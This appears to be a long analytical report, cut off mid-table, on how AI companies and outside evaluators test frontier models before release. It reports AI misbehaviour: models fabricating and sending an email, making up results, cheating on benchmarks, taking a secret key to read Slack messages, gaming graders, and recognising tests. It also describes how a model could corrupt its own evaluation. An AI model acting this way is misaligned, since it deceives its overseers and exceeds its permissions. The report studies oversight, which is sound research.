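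This approach helped with some problems in Opus 4.6 but not others. API customers had been able to write the start of a Claude model's answer and let the model continue, which was a common route to misuse. Anthropic removed this option for Opus 4.6 without having to retrain the model. Anthropic also changed the instructions in its coding tool, and the model then took risky steps without permission less often. But when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through windows and buttons, it kept taking such steps even when instructed not to. For instance, if it could not find an email it was supposed to forward, it sometimes made one up and sent that.

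A company can also restrict who gets the model or what they may do with it. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's hacking ability, though its safety framework did not require this. It also urged its partners, for alignment reasons, not to use the model where a reckless action could do hard-to-reverse damage. A company that restricts a model gives up most of the sales, and one that postpones a release gives them up for a while. OpenAI accepted that loss when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

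The least disruptive option is to release the model and disclose the fault. Anthropic did so with Claude Sonnet 5, which was better aligned than its predecessor on most measures but slightly more willing to follow a harmful system prompt. Opus 4.8 is a more serious case. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* reports that what most concerned Anthropic during training was the model's growing tendency to speculate about how graders would score its work. A model that thinks this way may learn to appear successful without doing the task well. Anthropic put the finding in the summary of a 244-page system card and released the model, noting that outward dishonesty had fallen.

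Disclosing a fault lets careful customers adjust and other researchers investigate, but it does not change the model. Disclosure alone is adequate for a small regression but would not be for a fault that might lead to a catastrophe.

Published cases probably make companies look more reliant on quick fixes than they are, because system cards often don't mention faults that engineers removed by retraining before launch. The Mythos Preview card is unusual in describing the failures of early versions at length.

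### Claude Opus 4.6: testing under time pressure

Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results, which Anthropic disclosed in a passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". The worry is that a misaligned model could use this access to distort its own evaluation. Suppose an engineer in a hurry asks the model to repair a grading program that keeps crashing. The model could make the grader more lenient, or classify its own worst answers as technical errors, and the engineer might approve the change without understanding it.

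Anthropic thought the risk was small because the test results were clean and because it believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model that coherently pursues dangerous goals. Critics called relying on the test results circular, since a model able to corrupt the tests could also have removed the evidence.

The objection is right about the test results, but Anthropic had other evidence. Staff had used the model for ordinary work, and the UK AI Security Institute had tested it separately. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 also argues that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment, partly because it was too unreliable on complex tasks. The report also cites experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard researchers have found it to produce coherently misaligned models, even for research.

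Those arguments are fairly persuasive for February 2026, but they get weaker as models improve, partly because they rely on the model being unreliable. Opus 4.6 was already much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed when testers told it to. Experience with earlier models is also only as informative as the tests Anthropic ran on them.

Ordinary mistakes were probably a bigger danger than sabotage. Opus 4.6 sometimes made up results when a tool failed, which is a problem in an assistant that analyses test results, whatever its goals. After the launch, on 17 February and 6 March, Anthropic lowered its published scores on two benchmarks because a better detector had found more cases in which the model had cheated or reached answers by unintended routes. No score fell by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Two months after the launch, Anthropic reported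 a bug that had limited how much text some models could take in during its tests of AI research ability. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and its earlier conclusions stood. These errors were small, and nothing suggests that the model caused them.

Anthropic also tried a Claude-based check on the same AI research tests, and it found grading failures and a task in which Opus 4.6 had repeatedly broken the rules. With Opus 4.5, staff had found that kind of rule-breaking only by reading transcripts themselves. A company that banned the use of models as testers would have to hire more people, test less or launch later.

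### The survey of sixteen staff

Time pressure was one difficulty in assessing Opus 4.6. Another was that the automated tests had become too easy to show that the model was below the threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. That threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In a test of making software run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup.

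That left the survey of 16 staff as the main evidence. Staff judged whether, with three months of work on the surrounding tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, was more pessimistic about the model's abilities. It published the result as 0 out of 16.

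Anthropic had a reason to follow up with the five, because several had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. But it doesn't report following up with the other eleven, and checking only one side's answers can move the total in only one direction. Anthropic also hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold.

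The survey mattered less than it might seem, because crossing the threshold would have required a level of security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. When it launched Opus 4.5, the company had promised to write such a case for every more capable frontier model, so that it would not have to rely on judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The *Sabotage Risk Report* fulfilled that promise.

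In the next survey, one of 18 staff thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had at least a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not do so this time, which made the survey weaker. Anthropic based its decision mostly on staff's everyday experience with the model, which they found was not close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones.

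### Models as reviewers

Anthropic also has models review its written conclusions. It gave Opus 4.5 access to internal reports on Opus 4.6 and asked for an overall judgement. Opus 4.5 found real progress but warned that Opus 4.6's eagerness to finish tasks could override caution. Anthropic called this judgement largely fair, but added that Claude did not yet have the research skills to be an independent authority.

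Mythos Preview reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7, which was released in April 2026. According to allthings.how, the model wrote that Anthropic had prepared the assessment under time pressure, that questions about evaluation awareness remained open, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed. Its agreement is stronger evidence than the model's remark, since the company knows how rushed its staff were. Time pressure had therefore affected two consecutive Opus releases. Mythos Preview's review for the next release, Opus 4.8, was milder. It found no false statements and recommended adding a test for models that learn to game their training.

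Claude models might go easy on other Claude models. Anthropic tested this by telling models that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether their scores went up. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. This is good evidence against favouritism, but a Claude grader could still miss the same faults as the Claude model it is grading. A comparison that included outside graders helps more with that problem. Models from OpenAI and Google scored transcripts alongside a Claude model in 362 scenarios from Anthropic's public auditing tool, and Opus 4.6 ranked at or near the top on safety.

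### What a deadline favours

Close to a launch, a good test is one that a team already has, can run in hours and can repeat on the final version. The behavioural audit meets these requirements. Researchers spent many days writing its scenarios, but they can reuse most of them for the next model, and testing another snapshot mainly takes computing power. Interpretability tools also meet the requirements once somebody has built them.

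The 24-hour review before staff could widely use Mythos Preview is an extreme case. About a dozen small teams ran checks in parallel, including a reduced version of the audit and a replay of a week's real coding requests. Anthropic later concluded that the short window had encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures, and that they had not tested long tasks hard enough. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored use by staff. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models and to rehearse it on an earlier snapshot.

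Studies with human participants are hard to fit into a tight release schedule. In one trial, Anthropic had biologists use its models to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. The participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical errors with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, but because participants had one day less with Opus 4.6, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the model. Research into why training produces an unwanted behavior is also hard to fit in. A team can measure the behavior and patch it before a launch without knowing its cause, and by the time someone could find the cause, the team is testing another model.

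In return, a launch gives alignment researchers resources they would otherwise struggle to get: hundreds of hours of colleagues' time, a great deal of computing power, and access to the training records and unfinished versions of one of the most capable models in existence. A company could provide all this without a launch date, but managers who need the results before they can sell the model have a strong reason to pay for it.

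Frequent launches also give researchers repeated chances to work on the same fault. A small experiment on Opus 4.6 found that the model was easier to misuse when it operated ordinary computer programs. In one test it typed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Anthropic found the same weakness when it repeated the experiment on Opus 4.5, so the company's alignment training had evidently been less effective in that setting for some time. Two months later, Anthropic reported major improvements on this problem in Mythos Preview.

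System cards give Anthropic a regular place to publish such results, including results about older models. Using tools it developed for Opus 4.6, Anthropic found faults in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 that its launch assessments had missed. Both models had by then been on sale for more than two months. Anthropic judged that none of the faults was a major new safety risk.

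## How long outside testers get

A company's own staff can test a model throughout its training, but outside testers usually get access to it only days or weeks before its release.

Companies do not disclose these testing windows in any standard form. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected those that companies and testers had mentioned publicly up to spring 2026. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has published summaries for some later models. It had API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days (METR, 2026) and to Opus 5.5 for the same length of time (METR, 2026).

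| Model | Release | Tester | Main subject | Access or testing began | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | Capabilities | 3 September | 6 days' access |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Capabilities | Not given | 7 days' access |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Capabilities | Not given | About a week's work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Capabilities | Not given | Three weeks' work |
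| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Capabilities, some sabotage | 10 July | Three weeks' work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Alignment | 22 September | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Capabilities | 4 November | Two weeks' work |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Alignment | 13 November | 8 days' testing |
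| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Alignment | Not given | 3 working days' testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Biology | Not given | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | Biology | 2 April | 8 days' testing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR | Capabilities | Not given | 10 business days' access |
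| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | METR | Capabilities | Not given | 10 business days' access |

The testing lengths for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card, and those for September 2026 come from METR. The rest come from miclchen's quotations from system cards and testers' reports, so any error in them is repeated here. Many testers never disclose how long they had, and their testing periods may be shorter or longer than these.

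### Access time and working time

A tester may have access for longer than it spends testing. METR received its first snapshot of GPT-5 four weeks before the release, delivered preliminary results after 22 days, and described the evaluation as three weeks' work. It got o1-preview nine days before launch and stopped testing after six days. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had a one-week window for Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of trying to draw out harmful behaviour. OpenAI and METR reported different lengths for the o3 evaluation, 15 days and three weeks respectively, but these would agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

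The number of questions a tester can ask the model also matters. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit. This is a serious handicap in large tests. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, so one attempt at every task could use more than five billion tokens. Testers may get less done in two weeks with a low usage limit than in one week without a limit.

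### Have the windows shrunk?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts the testing time at six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week after the cut, and quotes a tester who called the change "reckless".

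The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, because the six months cover a whole programme of testing and nobody has published how long each tester had. But the time testers get probably did fall. Some outside testers had versions of GPT-4o from about ten weeks before its launch, whereas METR had seven days with GPT-4.5.

METR then got more time. It had three weeks to test o3 and published that work five days after the Financial Times story appeared. It had three weeks again for GPT-5 and has had about two weeks for each later model in the table. The UK institute had under a week, then eight days, then three working days, which is too few cases to establish a trend. On this evidence, testing windows shortened sharply between 2023 and early 2025 and have varied since.

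That doesn't refute the testers who told Axios in 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks, because METR is one of the best-known evaluators and less prominent groups may get worse terms. As models improve, testers also learn less in the same amount of time, because easy tests stop being informative and hard ones take time and money to build. The head of EquiStamp, a company that builds such tests, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

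### What testers drop

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what outside testers can do in different amounts of time. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and try basic prompts and attacks, which often reveals only the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. With 20 business days or more, they can do much of this and run each test enough times to get statistically reliable results.

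METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows roughly what outside testers can do in two weeks. METR ran its standard tasks, checked for cheating, and read through failed attempts by an earlier snapshot of the model, which turned up seven faulty tasks. Without those tasks, METR's estimate of the longest task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person, rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also tried the model with OpenAI's own coding software, but infrastructure problems kept it from using exactly the same tasks, so the comparison was incomplete. METR relied on several statements from OpenAI that it had not verified, for example that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

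When outside testers are short of time, new tests are among the first things they cut. For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) used a minimal set of tasks, including 38 of its hardest software tasks, to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well on them to establish a limit, and METR would have needed to develop harder tasks to find one. It instead drew on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee) and used its own tests as a supplement. A tester in this position still contributes expert judgement, but it relies on evidence from the company it is assessing.

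Outside testers often leave out alignment as well. METR did not try to establish whether Opus 5.5 had any particular alignment properties, and it did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the table, the testers who concentrated on alignment had between three working days and eight days, while METR often had two or three weeks to test capabilities. Testers also leave things out for reasons other than lack of time. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR left out the risk that a model sabotages its own developer, partly because a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with OpenAI.

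Short windows also lose a larger share of their time to setting up the tests. If set-up takes two working days and testers then find 5% of the remaining faults a day (the invented rate used earlier to work out the cheapest release date), they would find about 5% of the faults in three working days, 33% in ten and 59% in twenty. Testers given three days instead of ten would have just under a third of the time but find less than a sixth as many faults.

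### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, received an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and a second two days later. In preliminary tests Apollo found no extreme misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary it wrote with Anthropic, Apollo asked readers not to count its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

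The UK AI Security Institute did report findings on the same model after three working days. It used a set of tasks to test one risk, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and compared the results with those for two older models. It found no sabotage. In its tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the older models, which is hard to reconcile with Apollo's experience. Different tests or different snapshots could explain the gap, but neither organisation had much time to investigate.

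Apollo's decision was sensible, and so was the institute's, since it published its limitations along with its results. A few more days would probably not have changed Apollo's mind, because the experiments it needed did not yet exist. Testers could develop those experiments between launches, but would still need time with the new model to check that the experiments work on it. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. That method also requires access to the model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

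### Access by invitation

Outside testing before release mostly depends on companies agreeing to it, because only the developer can provide the model. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it, and METR has evaluated Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers who want early access therefore have to stay on companies' "good side", and that this leads to short testing windows and limited access. A tester that complains too much about getting only three days may not get early access next time.

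Payment is a smaller problem, at least for METR. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. Losing a company's goodwill wouldn't threaten METR's finances, but it would stop METR from testing that company's unreleased models.

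Companies also have some control over what testers publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, as METR (2026) disclosed, on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but METR wrote the first drafts and approved the final text.

Unwelcome findings have still been published under these terms. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software, and OpenAI approved the post. Anthropic published Apollo's refusal to give a verdict. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. They reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions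 changed. This is encouraging, but outsiders can't know which criticisms a tester softened or left out.

### Longer windows and earlier snapshots

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says 20 business days are often necessary when a system is substantially new. METR's access to GPT-5 began 20 business days before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks. No other entry in the table is known to come as close to 20 business days. METR's recent windows are half that length, and the UK institute's window for Opus 4.6 was less than a sixth.

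A minor update may not need 20 days. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access could be enough for a minor update, and recommend deeper access when capabilities jump. But the developer usually decides which kind of model it has before the tests, which are partly meant to find that out.

Longer windows could delay launches. Going from 10 to 20 business days adds two weeks. If a late flagship cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue, as in the earlier example, a two-week delay would cost about $31 million. The company also has to assign staff to supervise the testers and protect its secrets, though Charnock and colleagues argue that a dedicated contact person and standard terms would reduce the burden.

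Testers' own capacity is another limit. Anthropic's fourteen launch dates between November 2025 and November 2026 were on average 27 days apart. A team that spent the full twenty business days (28 calendar days) on each launch, one after another, would spend all its time on Anthropic's launches and still fall behind. METR published its findings on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and on Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 the next day.

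A company can avoid delaying the launch by giving testers an earlier snapshot. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) completed its observations 47 days before they appeared at launch. But the model may change in the meantime, as Opus 4.5 did. The UK institute found that an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention that it was being tested. Anthropic reported that this improvement had disappeared by the end of training, so the institute's result did not hold for the released model.

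Testers can limit this problem by doing the slow work on an early snapshot and the quick checks on the final one, as Anthropic did in its biology tests of Mythos Preview. The institute later confirmed that its findings on Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the released version, and OpenAI gave METR the final snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol. Splitting the tests this way is probably the best arrangement for a company that will not move its launch date. Some evaluators, including Apollo's chief executive, want to start even earlier, during training, because a model can do harm before it is released.

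In December 2024 OpenAI also tried widening early access by inviting individual safety researchers to apply to test its next models, with applications closing on 10 January 2025. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* presents the programme as a supplement to formal testing. The programme could bring in new ideas, including tests that nobody at OpenAI had thought of, but OpenAI still chose who took part.

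### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. They could develop tests while a model was still in training, rather than waiting for a snapshot a week before launch.

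METR had already tried this on a small scale. One of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

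Two METR documents from 5 November show what fuller access can add. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. An outsider with ten days of API access would have found it much harder to make that case.

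In its companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know where they are taking METR's word.

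Deeper access brings other problems. Evaluators who hold a company's secrets become targets for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but an embedded team necessarily depends on that company for access.

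So far Anthropic has carried out its commitment for one team, and the alignment part has produced little public work. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues covered misalignment, but they had agreed to do it before the new arrangement and worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no alignment review of Anthropic based on the new access.

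## What tests before release can and cannot detect

A longer testing period helps only if the extra tests reveal something new. Testers can miss a fault because it is too rare to appear, because the tests differ too much from real use, or because the model recognises a test and behaves differently. Extra time does not help equally with all three problems.

### Rare behaviours

Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion p of its uses, and testers run n independent tests that resemble those uses. Each test goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once is therefore:

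1 − (1 − p)^n

A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100,000 tests, which is roughly the number of queries in Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6. Testers would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. If people use the model ten million times a day after launch, the behaviour will occur about ten times a day.

The same formula shows how much a clean result is worth. If n tests find nothing, the highest rate that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So:

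p ≈ 3/n

*Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic audited the model in 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 scenarios. If a behaviour appeared in none of those sessions, its rate is probably below 0.13%, or about one session in 770. That limit is slightly too low, because two sessions on the same scenario are not independent. It also applies only to scenarios that Anthropic designed to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows exactly how the rate in those scenarios relates to the rate in ordinary use.

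Doubling the number of tests only halves this limit, but a company can run many tests at once, so computing power is more of an obstacle than time. If each test cost a dollar (an invented figure), 3 million tests would cost $3 million, not much more than the $2.2 million that one day's delay would cost Anthropic in the earlier example.

Checking the results is harder. Suppose an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 10,000. In 3 million tests, it would raise about 300 false alarms alongside three real cases of the one-in-a-million behaviour, and people would have to tell them apart. A grader also counts only the faults it is set up to detect, which is partly how an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o reached the public in April 2025.

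Testers can find more failures by concentrating on the uses where failures are most likely. If 90% of the failures occurred in 1% of conversations, testing only those conversations would make failures 90 times as common in the tests, and about 33,000 tests would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing one. But testers have to know which 1% to choose. They can also search for prompts that make the model fail, and may find a very rare failure in an afternoon. If such a search finds nothing, the 3/n rule does not apply, because the searcher may have been looking in the wrong place.

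### Forecasting from small tests

A test result normally records only whether the model misbehaved. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each prompt by estimating the probability that the model will misbehave in response to it. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 would almost certainly pass a single test, but would probably fail if a few thousand people made the same request. When each prompt has its own probability, the chance of at least one failure becomes:

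1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk usually comes from the worst prompts, and a larger collection of prompts tends to contain worse ones. Let Q(n) be the probability of misbehaviour that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows this rule:

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k)

Researchers estimate the formula's constants, C and k, from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test, then use the formula to predict how often the riskiest prompt in a much larger set will cause a failure. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 causes a failure once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The formula then predicts a failure rate of about one in 460 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. Testers would probably see no failures from the original 1,000 prompts unless they tried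 each one many times.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, each asking how to make it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of the riskiest prompt, including some based on only 100 prompts, 72% were that accurate. Underestimating the risk is the worse mistake for safety, and their method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

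An error of a factor of ten is large, but the forecast can still help a company distinguish "almost never" from "several times a day". The bigger weakness is that most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, when a model could give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key term, and its forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the riskiest prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time.

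The researchers also tried the method on misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points when no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model may also act differently with real tools than it does in multiple-choice questions.

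The method assumes that the test prompts and the public's prompts come from the same distribution. This is reasonable for routine customer questions but not for attackers, who change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. Ten million uses a day is ten thousand times the size of a 1,000-prompt test, so use would exceed that range on the first day.

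### Tests made from real conversations

Developers usually write test prompts by hand, generate them with a model, or pick difficult cases from past use. None of these methods shows how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) presented a different method to complement the company's existing tests.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. An automated audit checks the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other models count the known kinds. After launch, OpenAI makes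 the same counts on real traffic and compares them with its forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, the API and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and finalised the forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had changed the method slightly after the model's launch.

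When the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's standard tests on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. That assumption was hard to improve on because many rates had barely changed.

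The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched for something. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, a problem engineers can work on. They calculate that a perfect copy of the software would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The audit would also have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but catching one fairly common fault is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

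Outside testers do not have OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, and an evaluator could prepare such a test long before getting access to a new model.

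Frequent releases probably make simulations based on past conversations more accurate, because people are likely to use a slightly better model much as they used the last one. These simulations are weakest when a new model can do something its predecessor could not, since past conversations contain few requests for it. They can also miss very rare faults. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would have only a 9.5% chance of including.

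### Long sessions with real tools

A conversation is easy to replay because the transcript contains everything needed. A coding agent's session is harder to replay because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services, which have changed by the time of the test. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would be realistic, but it could cause the damage the test is supposed to prevent.

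OpenAI addresses this by having a second model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A judge then saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

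OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each finished the same 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misalignment from Astra and 73 from Sol, a difference too large to be chance. In one case, while looking into duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service without asking and used it to read Slack messages. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. The simulated ending also fooled a newer judge only 42.6% of the time.

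The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, this suggests that such actions occur in fewer than about one task in 18,000, if the monitor would have recognised such a plan. A company whose agents do a million tasks a day could still have about 55 such cases daily.

These simulations replace only the last turn of a session, though that turn can include many actions. They therefore provide little evidence about faults that build up over days. Anthropic's 24-hour review of an early Mythos Preview was also weakest on long tasks.

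### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness was already making tests less reliable in 2025. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. It explained that the model had often remarked that it was being tested and that all the scenarios were variants of three basic stories, so it suspected that the model had also recognised tests when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

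Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognize. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every set of traditional tests, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. But it labelled only 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled. On this measure, making tests from real conversations almost stops the model from telling them apart from real use.

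Measurements from 2026 are hard to compare because testers count different things. Some read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic also looks at the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from Anthropic's audit, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The table shows the main results, including those from Apollo Research's tests of Astra.

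| Model | Setting | Sign of awareness | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
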